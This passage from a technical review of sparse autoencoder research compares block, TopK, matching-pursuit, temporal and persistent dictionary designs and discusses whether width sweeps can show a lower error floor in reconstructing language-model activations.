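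Some features split between two blocks even when there were as many blocks as features. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions. They calculated that the mixture could reach a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but none of their four training methods reached it. Once a feature had settled in one block, moving it to another would have raised the loss for a long time. A plateau in the error of trained dictionaries could therefore come partly from solutions that training cannot escape, even when it runs to convergence.

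### Sequential encoders and context

A matching-pursuit encoder, which chooses latents one at a time, could help most with the noise-like components that Gao and colleagues suspect of causing the floor. On pure noise, their ordinary SAEs scaled with less than half the exponent that the counting argument allows. If a sequential encoder came closer to that limit, a curve with a large noise component would flatten less, and the fitted floor could be lower.

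Testing this prediction requires training with the sequential encoder at several widths. The language experiment in *From Flat to Hierarchical* compared matching pursuit with ReLU and TopK SAEs at about 100 active latents, using a four-layer model trained on simple stories. All the dictionaries had the same width, four times the activation dimension, so the results cannot be used to estimate the slope or the floor.

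Other designs use the preceding text. Much of an activation may be predictable from earlier tokens, but an ordinary SAE re-encodes that part at every token. *Priors in Time* (2025) introduces Temporal Feature Analysis, which first predicts the activation from past activations and then encodes the remainder sparsely. The predicted part is dense, so counting only the sparse latents would understate the code's size.

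*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the effect of this extra capacity. Its SAE carries latent values forward from earlier tokens, so more of them are nonzero than in an ordinary SAE. To compare methods at equal code size, the test kept only the K largest values that each decoder used and set the rest to zero. Temporal Feature Analysis then lost much of its accuracy. The persistent SAE reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, so carrying values forward did not lower the error at that size.

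The test may underrate Temporal Feature Analysis, which was trained to use a dense code and could not adapt when most of it was removed. The method might also do better if it were judged by description length. If a receiver already has the earlier activations, a prediction computed from them needs few extra bits, as when a video file stores only the changes between frames. But if the receiver has only sparse reconstructions of the earlier tokens, the errors in those reconstructions carry over into the prediction.

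### Width sweeps

To show that the floor has moved, we need results from at least three widths for each type of dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi report prediction scores for two widths, both with 120 active coefficients. Doubling the width to 24,576 directions raised the score from 98.5% to 98.7% for blocks and from 99.5% to 99.6% for TopK. These figures are too coarse to compare the slopes, and they measure the effect on text prediction, not the variance explained. Jerpelea and Ananthram varied the number of blocks from 128 to 512, but they were studying how features split.

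*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does fit error against width for a modified dictionary. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a network component from its input. The layers share a budget averaging k active latents per layer, rather than each activating exactly k, so a layer can use more latents on tokens where they are more useful. With k = 10, the FVU fell as n^(−0.16) as the width n grew from 8,192 to 32,768 latents, so doubling the width lowered the error by about 11%.

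The fit is a power law without a floor term, but a fourfold range of widths is too short to rule out a floor. If half the error at 8,192 latents were a permanent floor, an exponent of 0.365 for the other half would give the same average slope. At the middle width, that curve would lie only 0.8% below the fitted power law. The fitted slope is steeper than the 0.10 that the joint law for GPT-4 gives over the same widths at k = 32, but the models, sparsities and prediction targets all differ. Testing whether sharing the budget lowers the floor would require fitting transcoders with and without sharing on the same model, over a much wider range of widths.
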